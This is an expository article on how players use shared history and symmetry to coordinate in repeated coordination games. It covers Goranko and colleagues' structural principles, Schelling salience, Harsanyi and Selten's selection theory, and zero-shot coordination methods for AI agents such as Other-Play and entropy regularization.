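# How agents use shared history to break symmetry in repeated coordination games

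## The coordination problem, symmetry and shared history

In a coordination game, the players do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination fits. The textbook example is choosing which side of the road to drive on; another is deciding who should call back when a phone call drops. In the purest of these games, the players have no conflicting interests but can still fail, because each has to guess which of several equally good arrangements the other has in mind. If they can't talk and see no difference between the arrangements, success on a single attempt may depend on luck. If they fail and try again, they both know how the first attempt went.

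Two people walking towards each other on a narrow pavement play a game of this kind. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but both happen to choose the same side of the pavement and block each other. Both then step to the other side and block each other again. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this the "pavement tango" in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games* and treat it as a canonical case of repeated coordination.

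### The pavement as a game

Each walker can step to their own left or their own right. Because they face each other, they pass if both go left or both go right, and they collide otherwise. With 1 for success and 0 for failure, the payoffs (first walker, second walker) are:

| | Second walker: left | Second walker: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First walker: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First walker: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

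A player makes a pure choice by picking one option, or a mixed choice by giving each option a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium as a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

The pavement game has three equilibria: both walkers go left, both go right, or both toss a fair coin. A walker whose partner goes left with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $q$ by going left and $1-q$ by going right. These are equal at $q = 1/2$, so if one walker tosses a coin, the other can't do better than tossing one too. The coin toss is the worst of the three equilibria because it fails half the time, but the other two are mirror images, and the payoffs are the same for both. Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that all the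 game's symmetries leave unchanged, which in the pavement game is the coin toss.

The same table extends to any number of options. In a choice matching game, the players pick from $m$ indistinguishable options and win only if they all pick the same one. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, write the two-player version as $CM_m$. The pavement game is therefore $CM_2$, and two friends who have lost each other in a town with three possible meeting places are playing $CM_3$. Choice matching games are a type of win-lose coordination game, in which the players either all win or all lose. In other games of this type, a choice may win with several of the partner's choices, and some options can win with more of them than others do.

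### Ignoring names

Drivers solve $CM_2$ every day by keeping to the side their country prescribes, but the theory starts from players who have no such rule. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, imagine players from different cultures, or even different galaxies, who know the structure of the game and know that they all want to win, but share no customs. This strict assumption keeps games of this kind from becoming trivial. If players could rely on names, they could agree in advance to always take the alphabetically first winning combination.

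Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, use a thought experiment to show why names don't help such players. Suppose each player hires a separate game theorist, who draws up the payoff table and labels the options A, B, C and D in an arbitrary order. "Play A" is then useless advice, because one theorist's A may be the other's C. The advice has to work however the theorists write the game down.

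A renaming is a relabelling of players and options that leaves the game's structure unchanged. On the pavement, swapping left and right for both walkers is a renaming, because winning pairs still win. Swapping them for only one walker is not, because it turns wins into losses. Two choices are structurally equivalent if some renaming turns one into the other, so they differ only in name. A structural protocol is a rule for playing that ignores names and so treats structurally equivalent choices alike.

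In symbols, a win-lose coordination game is a structure $G = (A, C_1, \dots, C_n, W)$. Here $A$ is the set of all choices, $C_i$ is the set belonging to player $i$, and $W$ contains the winning combinations, with one choice from each player. The sets $C_i$ do not overlap: "left" for the first walker and "left" for the second are separate objects, $a_1$ and $a_2$. A renaming of $G$ is a pair $(\beta, h)$, where $\beta$ permutes the players and $h$ permutes the choices, such that

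- $c \in C_i$ exactly when $h(c) \in C_{\beta(i)}$, and
- $\{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$ wins exactly when $\{h(c_1), \dots, h(c_n)\}$ wins.

Choices $c$ and $d$ are structurally equivalent, written $c \sim d$, if some renaming has $h(c) = d$. A protocol gives each player $i$ a probability distribution $f_i$ over $C_i$. It is structural if $f_i(c) = f_{\beta(i)}(h(c))$ for every renaming and every choice $c$ of player $i$. (The full definition also covers renamings between two different write-ups of a game, which is the theorists' predicament.)

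The first round of $CM_m$ now has a short answer. Take any two options and exchange them for both players. The winning pairs stay winning pairs, so this is a renaming, and a structural protocol must give the two options equal probability. That holds for any two options, so each of the $m$ gets probability $1/m$. The players both land on a given option with probability $1/m^2$, there are $m$ options to land on, and the chance of success is

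$$m \cdot \frac{1}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m}.$$

This holds even if the players have not settled on the same structural protocol, since all structural protocols are the same in round one. A player cannot do better by deviating, because every choice succeeds with probability $1/m$ against a partner who picks uniformly. The chance of coordinating falls quickly as players are added. It is $(1/m)^{n-1}$ for $n$ players, or 1 in 64 for the four people whom Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics seat around a table with four identical objects.

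### What a failed round adds

The history is the record of what the players chose in earlier rounds, as far as they can see it. Here both players see everything, including the order of events, and play stops at the first success, whereas most work on repeated games adds up payoffs over many rounds. The history after $k$ rounds is written $H_k$. A renaming $h$ must now preserve the history as well as the game, so for each past round it must map the combination that the players chose onto itself. Each new round adds another such condition, so renamings can be ruled out as play goes on but never return, and choices that have become distinguishable remain so.

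In $CM_3$, the two friends have three meeting places, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Before anyone moves, the game has twelve renamings, because there are six ways to reorder the places, each with or without exchanging the friends. Suppose the first friend goes to $a$ and the second to $b$. Only two renamings preserve this outcome. One changes nothing, and the other exchanges both the friends and places $a$ and $b$. Both leave $c$ unchanged, so $c$ can now be distinguished from the other places without using its name, as the place where nobody went.

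Each friend can now return to the same place, go where the other was, or go to the untried place, and can describe all three options without naming a place. If both choose the first option or both choose the second, they miss each other again. If both go to the untried place, they meet. A structural protocol that sends players to the untried place therefore guarantees that they meet by the second round, although no structural protocol can guarantee that they meet in the first.

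History helps less in the pavement game. After a first failure, the walkers can again describe their options without names, as "repeat my step" and "change my step", so the record distinguishes two options that were interchangeable before. This distinction isn't useful, because the walkers collide again if both repeat, and collide on the other side if both change. They need to act differently, but a structural protocol must give both the same probability $p$ of repeating, because the surviving renaming exchanges the two walkers. Their chance of success is therefore $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of $1/2$ only at $p = 1/2$. History helps when it leaves a choice that works if both players make it, and a failed round with two options doesn't leave one.

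The two games also show why there are two ways to measure speed. The expected coordination time is the average number of rounds up to and including the first success. The guaranteed coordination time is the number of rounds within which success is certain, or infinity if there is no such number. In $CM_3$ the friends who use the untried place succeed in round one with probability $1/3$ and otherwise in round two, so their expected time is

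$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 = \tfrac{5}{3},$$

and their guaranteed time is 2. On the pavement, coin-tossing walkers succeed with probability $1/2$ in every round. Their expected time is 2 rounds, hardly longer, but their guaranteed time is infinite. They will collide ten times running about once in a thousand meetings, and no structural protocol puts a ceiling on it.

### Two senses of "focal point"

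Kuusisto and Rönnholm call the untried meeting place a focal point. The phrase comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who meant something else by it, so the two senses need separate names.

A salient option, or Schelling's focal point, stands out because of its name, position or cultural meaning. People who have lost each other in a city might all head for the main railway station, even on the first attempt, if they share enough background to find the same place prominent. A structurally unique choice is one that cannot be turned into another by renaming, except into choices that win together with it. For example, "the untried place" for one friend is equivalent to "the untried place" for the other, but this is harmless because the two choices win together. Finding a structurally unique choice doesn't require a common culture, only a view of the same game and the same record.

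Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics use a table of four objects to separate two ways a label can help players coordinate, by being familiar or merely by being the odd one out. If one object is of a different kind from the other three, players can single it out even if they have never seen either kind before. If there are two objects of each kind, counting no longer helps. Players can then narrow the choice to two objects if they all rank one kind above the other, but otherwise they have to pick one of the four at random.

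A structurally unique option does not always settle the choice, though, because a game can have several. Kuusisto and Rönnholm give an example in $CM_5$, with options $a$ to $e$. In round one the first player picks $a$ and the second picks $b$. In round two the first player switches to $b$, and the second picks $c$. Now $b$ is the only option that both have tried, $a$ is the only one that just the first player has tried, and $c$ is the only one that just the second player has tried. All three are structurally unique, and only $d$ and $e$ remain interchangeable. The players have also become distinguishable, since the first copied the partner's earlier choice and the second tried something new. Any of the three unique options would guarantee success in round three if both players chose it. Kuusisto and Rönnholm grant that the players may need a convention to decide which one to choose, although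 they were supposed to coordinate without conventions.

### The main views and where they part

Goranko and colleagues develop the view that rational players should reason only from the pattern of winning combinations, and that this solves many games in a single round. A second view, which goes back to Schelling, is that players should use labels, or a common rule for handling them. A third is that players build on precedent. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analyse repeated games in which earlier choices become the focal points for later ones. Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, represents a fourth view, that players who begin with differing beliefs come to coordinate by learning.

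These four views disagree about whether players may rely on names, how much reasoning coordination takes, and whether two rational players must read the same record in the same way. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that they need not, and that players can learn nothing from a precedent unless some convention is already in place. It is also unclear how well any of the four views describes the agents that now have to coordinate in practice. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that agents built on language models coordinate poorly even in very small games. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), two copies of one model had to choose different targets with the randomness in their output switched off, and they did not complete a single episode.

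## The case for reasoning from the game's structure in one round

Choice matching games are a hard case because their options differ only in name. Goranko and colleagues argue that when the winning combinations form a less uniform pattern, rational players can often use that pattern to be certain of winning in a single round.

A principle here is a rule that narrows down what a player may choose in any game of this type. It solves a game if the players are certain to win when they all follow it, whichever permitted choices they make. The protocols give each player a set of permitted choices without probabilities, since the question is whether a win is certain. A principle is purely rational if every ideally rational agent would follow it in every game. "Never make a choice that is sure to lose" looks like a purely rational principle. "Make a choice that wins with a prime number of the partner's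 choices" also ignores names, but it does not look purely rational because players would follow it only as a convention.

### From sure losses to dominated choices

Suppose two players have two options each, and only one of the four combinations wins. Each player then has an option that loses whatever the partner does, and if both avoid it, they win. Now suppose that three of the four combinations win. Avoiding losing options no longer helps, because neither player has one, but each has an option that wins whatever the partner does and can choose that. A player can apply either principle without any belief about the partner, including whether the partner wants to win.

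If each player in the second game also gets a third option that always loses, the option that used to be a sure winner fails when the partner picks the losing one. It is a sure winner again for a player who trusts the partner to avoid sure losses, but Goranko and colleagues show that players do not need this trust. They call a choice optimal if it wins whenever any of the player's other choices would win. The old sure winner is still optimal in the enlarged game, so a player can choose it without predicting what the partner will do.

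With three players, optimal choices solve more games. Goranko and colleagues use the example of three robbers from a children's book who want to steal a cake from a bakery. Casper has a crowbar for the front door, Jonathan has a lantern for the dark basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need at either entrance. A constable scatters them before they agree on an entrance. They get the cake if Jesper meets Casper at the front door or Jonathan at the basement. None of them has a choice that is sure to win or sure to lose. The front door is optimal for Casper, however, because if he goes to the basement, the robbers succeed only if Jesper and Jonathan are both there, and then they don't need him. The basement is optimal for Jonathan for the same reason. Jesper has no optimal choice, but he will find the right partner at either entrance.

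In two-player games, looking for optimal choices solves only the games that players could already solve by crossing out losing choices and then looking for a sure winner. The next principle, dropping weakly dominated choices, solves more games. One choice weakly dominates another if it wins in all the same cases and in at least one more. If players commonly believe that everyone drops the dominated choices, they can repeat the step in the smaller game that remains.

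The game $G(Z_3)$ needs two rounds of this. Each player has three options, and the winning pairs form a single path, $a_1 - a_2 - b_1 - b_2 - c_1 - c_2$, in which neighbours win together:

| | $a_2$ | $b_2$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

1. For player 1, $a_1$ wins only with $a_2$, while $b_1$ wins with $a_2$ and $b_2$, so $b_1$ weakly dominates $a_1$. For player 2, $b_2$ weakly dominates $c_2$ in the same way. Nothing dominates $c_1$ yet, because it is the only choice that wins with $c_2$.
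2. The players cross out $a_1$ and $c_2$ together. Player 1 still has $b_1$ and $c_1$, and player 2 has $a_2$ and $b_2$. They could still lose by choosing $c_1$ and $a_2$.
3. In this smaller game, $b_1$ wins with both remaining options and $c_1$ only with $b_2$. Likewise, $b_2$ wins with both and $a_2$ only with $b_1$. The players cross out $c_1$ and $a_2$.
4. Only $b_1$ and $b_2$ remain, and they win together.

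In the third step, player 1 can discard $c_1$ only if confident that player 2 won't choose $c_2$. Longer paths need longer chains of such beliefs. If each player has $n$ options, elimination takes $n-1$ rounds, so a path with ten options each takes nine rounds.

The players also have to cross out dominated choices simultaneously. Suppose player 1 first removes $a_1$, then works out that player 2 will drop both $a_2$ and $c_2$, leaving only $b_2$. Then $b_1$ and $c_1$ look equally good to player 1, who may pick $c_1$. Player 2 can start from the other end of the path and end up with $a_2$ by the same reasoning, in which case they lose a game they could have won for certain.

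### Bad symmetries

Elimination achieves nothing when the options win with separate sets of the partner's options, because then no option does everything that another does and more. In the following game there is one lone winning pair, $a_1$ with $a_2$, and there are two identical larger parts:

| | $a_2$ | $b_2$ | $c_2$ | $d_2$ | $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
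| $c_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

$b_1$ wins with two of the partner's options, while $a_1$ wins with only one. But any reason for player 1 to choose $b_1$ is an equally good reason to choose $c_1$, and player 2 can't tell the two larger parts apart either. If both players went for the larger parts, they would end up in the same one only half the time.

Goranko and colleagues turn this into a general test. Write $[x]$ for the set of all choices structurally equivalent to $x$. For a combination $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with one choice from each player, let

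$$S_i = C_i \cap \big([x_1] \cup \dots \cup [x_n]\big),$$

which is the set of player $i$'s choices that are structurally equivalent to something in the combination. The combination exhibits a bad symmetry if the players can lose by each picking some choice from their own $S_i$. A choice generates a bad symmetry if every combination that contains it exhibits one. The principle is to never make a choice that generates a bad symmetry, if possible.

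In the game above, $b_1$ is equivalent to $c_1$, and $b_2$, $c_2$, $d_2$ and $e_2$ are all equivalent. The winning pair $(b_1, b_2)$ has $S_1 = \{b_1, c_1\}$ and $S_2 = \{b_2, c_2, d_2, e_2\}$, and choices from these sets can form the losing pair $(b_1, d_2)$. The other winning pairs in the larger parts fail in the same way, and combining a choice from the lone pair with one from a larger part always loses. Only $(a_1, a_2)$ remains. It has $S_1 = \{a_1\}$ and $S_2 = \{a_2\}$, so the players choose $a_1$ and $a_2$ and are certain to win.

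Unlike taking a sure winner, this advice depends on what the partner does. If player 2 picks at random, $a_1$ wins one time in five and $b_1$ wins two times in five, so player 1 should choose the lone pair only if player 2 can be expected to choose it too. Goranko and colleagues defend that expectation by arguing that rational players without conventions must treat equivalent choices alike, and that each player knows this about the other.

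The test also detects symmetries between the players. Suppose a game has a lone winning pair, a part in which one option of player 1 wins with two options of player 2, and a mirror image of that part with the roles reversed. If player 1 favours the option that wins with two, the same reasoning leads player 2 to favour the corresponding option in the mirrored part, and they fail to coordinate. Once they rule this out, only the lone pair remains. Goranko and colleagues note that this resembles Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that the other players reason as you do.

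The domination and symmetry principles solve different games. In the game with two identical larger parts, no option dominates any other, so elimination removes nothing. In the reverse case, player 1 has an option $a_1$ that wins with all three of player 2's options and an option $b_1$ that wins only with $a_2$. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are sure to win, and elimination selects them immediately. But the symmetry principle rules out nothing. The pair $(b_1, a_2)$ wins and neither choice in it has an equivalent, while the only counterpart of $(a_1, b_2)$ is $(a_1, c_2)$, which also wins. Players who relied on symmetry alone could choose $b_1$ and $b_2$ and lose.

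Some games can be solved by either symmetry or elimination. If you reverse the path of $G(Z_3)$ and swap the players, you get the same game, and only the middle pair, $b_1$ with $b_2$, passes the symmetry test. Without eliminating anything, the players reach the same answer that took two rounds to find by elimination, and the same holds for a path of any length.

A player can also follow both principles at once. Goranko and colleagues prove that if a choice doesn't generate a bad symmetry, no choice that weakly dominates it does either, so elimination can never remove all of a player's safe choices. Together, the principles solve some games that neither solves alone. However, players have to look for symmetries in the original game, before eliminating any choices. Suppose a game consists of the path $G(Z_3)$ and two lone winning pairs. Elimination shrinks the path to its middle pair, which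 leaves the three lone pairs of $CM_3$, where nothing stands out. In the original game, the middle pair of the path was different from the two lone pairs, and the players could have won by choosing it.

### Harsanyi and Selten's requirement

Economists had asked for solutions that don't depend on names long before this. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave a procedure for picking one equilibrium in every finite game. They required the choice to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, so that relabelling the players or options can't change it. A symmetric game must therefore have a symmetric solution. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics later built on the same relabellings, and Other-Play, a method for training artificial agents, also uses this requirement.

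Only the coin toss meets the requirement in the pavement game. Harsanyi and Selten accept it as a solution because no player has a reason to abandon it. Goranko and colleagues agree about how the walkers can behave, but they call the game unsolvable because they count a game as solved only if the players are certain to win.

Harsanyi and Selten also needed a way to choose between equilibria with different payoffs. One of their rules is payoff dominance: if one equilibrium gives every player more than another does, prefer it. The usual test case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each go after a stag or settle for a hare:

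| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Payoff dominance selects the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is riskier. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag yields $4p$ on average and hunting hare yields $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, so stag is better only if $p$ is above $2/3$. Harsanyi and Selten still gave payoff dominance priority. They conceded in a postscript that talking beforehand might not get players to the better equilibrium, and that a theorist who wants players to reach it has to build that into the definition of rationality.

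Gilbert (1990) argues in *Rationality, coordination, and convention* that rational agents may fail to reach an outcome even when it is the only one that everybody likes best. She adds that they may need something like an agreement before they can expect each other to do their part. Her objection also applies to the symmetry principle, because the lone winning pair is a good choice only for players who expect each other to choose it.

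Payoff dominance doesn't help players choose how to match in $CM_3$. The three ways of matching all pay more than picking at random, but they pay the same as each other, so players could single one out only by its name. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that there is still no agreed criterion for choosing among symmetric equilibria, and one game in its collection has 10,051 of them. It uses a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure as a benchmark, and 41% of the equilibria that the procedure selects require players to randomise.

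### Why no structural principle solves a choice matching game

In $CM_m$, all $2m$ choices are structurally equivalent, since renamings can exchange any two options and also the two players. For any starting pair, $S_1$ contains all of player 1's options and $S_2$ all of player 2's. Only $m$ of the $m^2$ pairs formed from these sets win, so with two or more options, every choice generates a bad symmetry. Since the principle only requires players to avoid such choices "if possible", they may choose anything.

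Goranko and colleagues prove that no structural principle solves a game in which every winning combination of choices exhibits a bad symmetry. Any protocol has to permit at least one combination. If that combination loses, the protocol doesn't guarantee a win. If it wins, it exhibits a bad symmetry. A structural protocol that permits a choice must also permit every equivalent choice, so in this case it permits some losing combination as well.

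Conversely, a single structural protocol solves every game in which at least one winning combination is free of bad symmetries. To construct it, Goranko and colleagues consider all the ways of writing a game as a string of zeros and ones and take the string that is smallest as a binary number. The players then aim for the first suitable winning combination in that string. This procedure doesn't depend on what the options are called, but it is arbitrary, and players could hardly arrive at it without agreeing on it beforehand. Given such an agreement, structure can solve exactly the games that have a winning combination free of bad symmetries. This excludes $CM_m$ for every $m$ above 1, and also the mirrored game described earlier if its lone pair is removed.

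### Using the same principles round after round

If a principle can't guarantee a win in one round, repeating it won't guarantee a win either if the players ignore the history, as Goranko and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper. Such a principle permits at least one losing combination of choices in round one. Players who disregard what has happened face the same permitted choices in every later round, so they can keep losing in the same way. If they pick at random among those choices, their chance of having won at least once can grow over time, but it never reaches certainty, as with the coin-tossing walkers.

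Of the principles that Goranko and colleagues list, only the symmetry-based ones can make use of the history. Weak domination depends only on which combinations win, and a failed round doesn't change that, so if $b_1$ didn't dominate $c_1$ before the round, it doesn't afterwards. The same applies to sure winners, sure losers and optimal choices. But a failed round can rule out renamings, so a choice that generated a bad symmetry in round one may no longer do so in round two. This is how symmetry-based reasoning leads the friends in $CM_3$ to the untried meeting place.

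The other principles can still help when combined with symmetry. Suppose a game consists of three identical copies of the path $G(Z_3)$. Elimination leads both players to choose the middle of a path but doesn't determine which path. If they choose different paths in round one, the history distinguishes the third path, so they can both choose its middle pair in round two and win.

### Where "purely rational" ends

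Goranko and colleagues are not sure how much of this counts as pure rationality. They define a purely rational principle as one that every ideally rational agent follows, but they leave "ideally rational agent" undefined, so they can't prove that any principle qualifies. They also leave open whether repeated elimination under common belief is purely rational, even if each single step is. Their strongest candidate combines repeated elimination with the symmetry principle, but they allow that it might conflict with another principle that has a better claim to being purely rational.

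The main test of proposed principles is whether they conflict, because if every ideally rational agent follows two principles, it must be possible to follow both. Some rules that seem sensible fail this test. For example, one rule might be to avoid the two-by-two parts of a game if there are several identical ones, and another might be to do the same for three-by-three parts. In a game made up of two identical parts of each size, a player who followed both rules would have nothing left to choose.

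A small game shows how hard the boundary is to draw. Each player has three options. One wins only with the partner's corresponding option, and each of the other two wins with either of the partner's other two. None of the principles discussed so far solves this game. A player could count winning matches and choose one of the two options that win more often, since each succeeds against a random partner with probability $2/3$ instead of $1/3$. Or a player could look for the simplest solution and choose the only option with a single winning match. The players are certain to win if they both use the same rule, but they lose if they use different ones. Nobody can follow both rules in this game, so at least one of them isn't purely rational, and Goranko and colleagues suspect that neither is.

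Counting can also do worse than choosing at random. In the mirrored game without its lone pair, random choice wins in four cases out of nine, but two players who both count always lose, because each picks the option that wins with two of the partner's options, and these two picks don't win together. The argument for counting was that the partner might choose at random, which players can no longer assume if they believe each other to be rational. Goranko and colleagues conclude that common belief in rationality may sometimes harm the players, since two people who expect nothing of each other may both count and win the three-option game.

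## The case for labels or a common rule in one round

In a choice matching game with $m$ options, two players who ignore the options' names match with probability $1/m$, and reasoning about the game's structure cannot improve on that. One response is to use the names. If most people think of heads before tails, two players who each choose the name they think of first will usually match. Another response is to keep ignoring arbitrary names and agree in advance on a common rule for working out what to do, without agreeing on the choice itself.

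### Names that people share

Schelling tested the first response informally and reported the results in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to make the same choice as a partner they could not talk to. Of 42 people asked to name heads or tails, 36 named heads. Of 41 asked to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 ticked the upper left one. He also asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

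If $p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$, two people drawn at random from a large group match with probability

$$\sum_k p_k^2.$$

The probability that two respondents match equals $1/m$ if all $m$ options are equally popular, and it grows as answers concentrate on fewer options. Schelling's respondents would have matched about 75% of the time on heads or tails, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the grid they would have matched at least a third of the time, compared with 6% for random choice. The meeting-place question shows how local such cues can be, since trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central.

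In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested whether people change their answers when they are trying to match a partner. They asked one group simply to give an answer and another to give the same answer as a partner. When the choice was heads or tails, 76% of the first group and 87% of the second said heads. The groups differed much more when asked for a positive number. The most common answer in the first group was 7, given by 11%, while in the second it was 1, given by 40%.

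Mehta and colleagues distinguish several kinds of salience. An option has primary salience if it comes to a player's mind, and secondary salience if players expect it to come to their partner's mind. The switch from 7 to 1 looks like what they call Schelling salience, where players look for a rule that would single out one answer if both followed it. One such rule is to pick the smallest positive number. It relies on the order of the numbers, which plays no part in the payoffs, so a structural protocol could not use it.

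### A common rule that ignores names

People who build artificial agents often can't rely on names, because the numbering inside a program is arbitrary. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic situations. The firms have not trained their cars together, but they could agree on how each will train its own. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule the firms should choose, a problem known as zero-shot coordination.

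The usual rule is self-play, in which one program controls both players and adjusts their policies (the probability of each action in each situation) to raise the joint score. Hu and colleagues illustrate a problem with self-play using a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers by chance, so two agents from separate training runs match with probability one in nine and score about 0.11 points on average.

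Other-Play changes what the agent practises against. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the average score when the players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, while Other-Play looks for those with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

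where $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random. In the lever game this works as follows:

1. The relabellings in $\Phi$ shuffle the nine 1-point levers in every possible way. They never move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same.
2. In each training game, the program draws one relabelling and applies it to the partner's policy.
3. If both policies favour a particular 1-point lever, the partner now pulls any of the nine with equal probability, and the average score is $1/9$. If both favour the 0.9 lever, the partner still pulls it, and the score is 0.9.
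4. Training raises the probability of whatever scores better, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

Across 30 training runs, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play. Agents trained by self-play scored 1.0 with copies of themselves but failed to coordinate with each other.

The 0.9 lever is structurally unique, but choosing it works only if the partner reasons the same way, as with the lone winning pair in the previous section. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained to do well with a mixed population of self-play agents would pick at random among the nine 1-point levers. Hu and colleagues argue that once both designers use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another learning rule.

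Other-Play gives designers a practical way to find the best name-free policy in games too large to analyse by hand, but the $1/m$ limit still applies if all the levers give the same reward.

Hu and colleagues' main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give a limited number of hints about colour or rank and score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in order. Swapping colours leaves the game unchanged, so the relabellings are the 120 ways of reordering five colours. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds. Agents trained with self-play alone averaged 23.97 points when paired with a copy of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. Other-Play raised the second average to 15.32 and left the first almost unchanged.

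Hu and colleagues closed part of the remaining gap by also training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable. With this training, cross-play scores reached 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The trial was small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

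Shuffling the colours does not remove every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention works however the colours are reordered, but an independently trained partner has no reason to share it.

### How much the designers may agree on

Hu and colleagues assumed that Other-Play always has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues show that it can have several, and that players following different ones can fail to coordinate. In a repeated game with two levers, for instance, players who have matched once can both repeat their choice or both switch, and these policies score equally under Other-Play.

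Treutlein and colleagues fix Other-Play with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies. All designers feed the resulting games into the same neural network, which has random weights and assigns each course of play a number that doesn't depend on labels. Each designer then keeps the policy with the highest average number. Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal for designers who share an algorithm but no labels. In two small games, it brought cross-play scores close to the optimum.

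Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless reject it as an answer to the original problem. The network's numbers are arbitrary, and designers who can agree on them in advance could just as well agree on a convention. They propose that designers should share only high-level ideas, not random seeds, parameters or code. They concede that this boundary is vague. For example, a preference for simple policies might count as a high-level idea, yet it would favour repeating over switching.

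Even under Other-Play, the best policy sometimes looks arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which two players try to match levers for two rounds, and one of them has an unrelated task in the third. Because the task distinguishes the players, an Other-Play policy can use it to decide who switches levers after a mismatch. This policy scores well without relying on names. Treutlein and colleagues would still prefer both players to randomise, because the task is no reason for the player who has it to switch rather than stay.

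Most cross-play tests pair agents from the same code with different random seeds, so they can't show how much agreement a method needs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this by evaluating how robust zero-shot coordination methods are to implementation details.

### Learned symmetries and enforced randomness

Other-Play also requires somebody to list the game's symmetries beforehand. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) had each agent discover its own. The agent trains several policies by self-play, searches for relabellings that turn these policies into others that score equally well, and then trains with Other-Play on the relabellings it found. These relabellings don't have to preserve the game's rules, so they cover more of the ways two good policies can differ than swapping colours does.

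Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, dispense with relabelling. They use ordinary self-play but add a large bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. Their smallest example pays both players the same amount:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

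Ordinary self-play leads both players to A or both to B, and agents from different runs average 0 points in a large population. Now suppose that the entropy bonus is strong enough to keep A and B equally likely, with probability $p$ each. Choosing A then earns

$$2p - 2p + (1 - 2p) = 1 - 2p$$

on average, and so does B, while C always earns 1. The agent therefore learns to choose C most often. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action, and every pair of agents earns 1 point.

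Forkel and colleagues prove that in every finite cooperative game, training with a large enough bonus ends at the same policy from any starting point. This policy must treat equivalent choices alike, because otherwise a relabelled copy would be a second end point. The proof assumes that the policy is a complete table of probabilities and that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. An earlier version also covered training in discrete, noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now state it only as a conjecture.

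Both methods did well in two-player Hanabi:

| Study | Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muglich and colleagues | Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| | Other-Play, 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| | Other-Play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Self-play, low entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| | Self-play, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

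The two studies' ordinary self-play agents differ by more than 11 points in cross-play, so the methods are best compared within each study. Still, raising just one setting of a standard algorithm brought cross-play scores almost level with self-play scores. This makes it less clear how much of the earlier failure was due to self-play itself.

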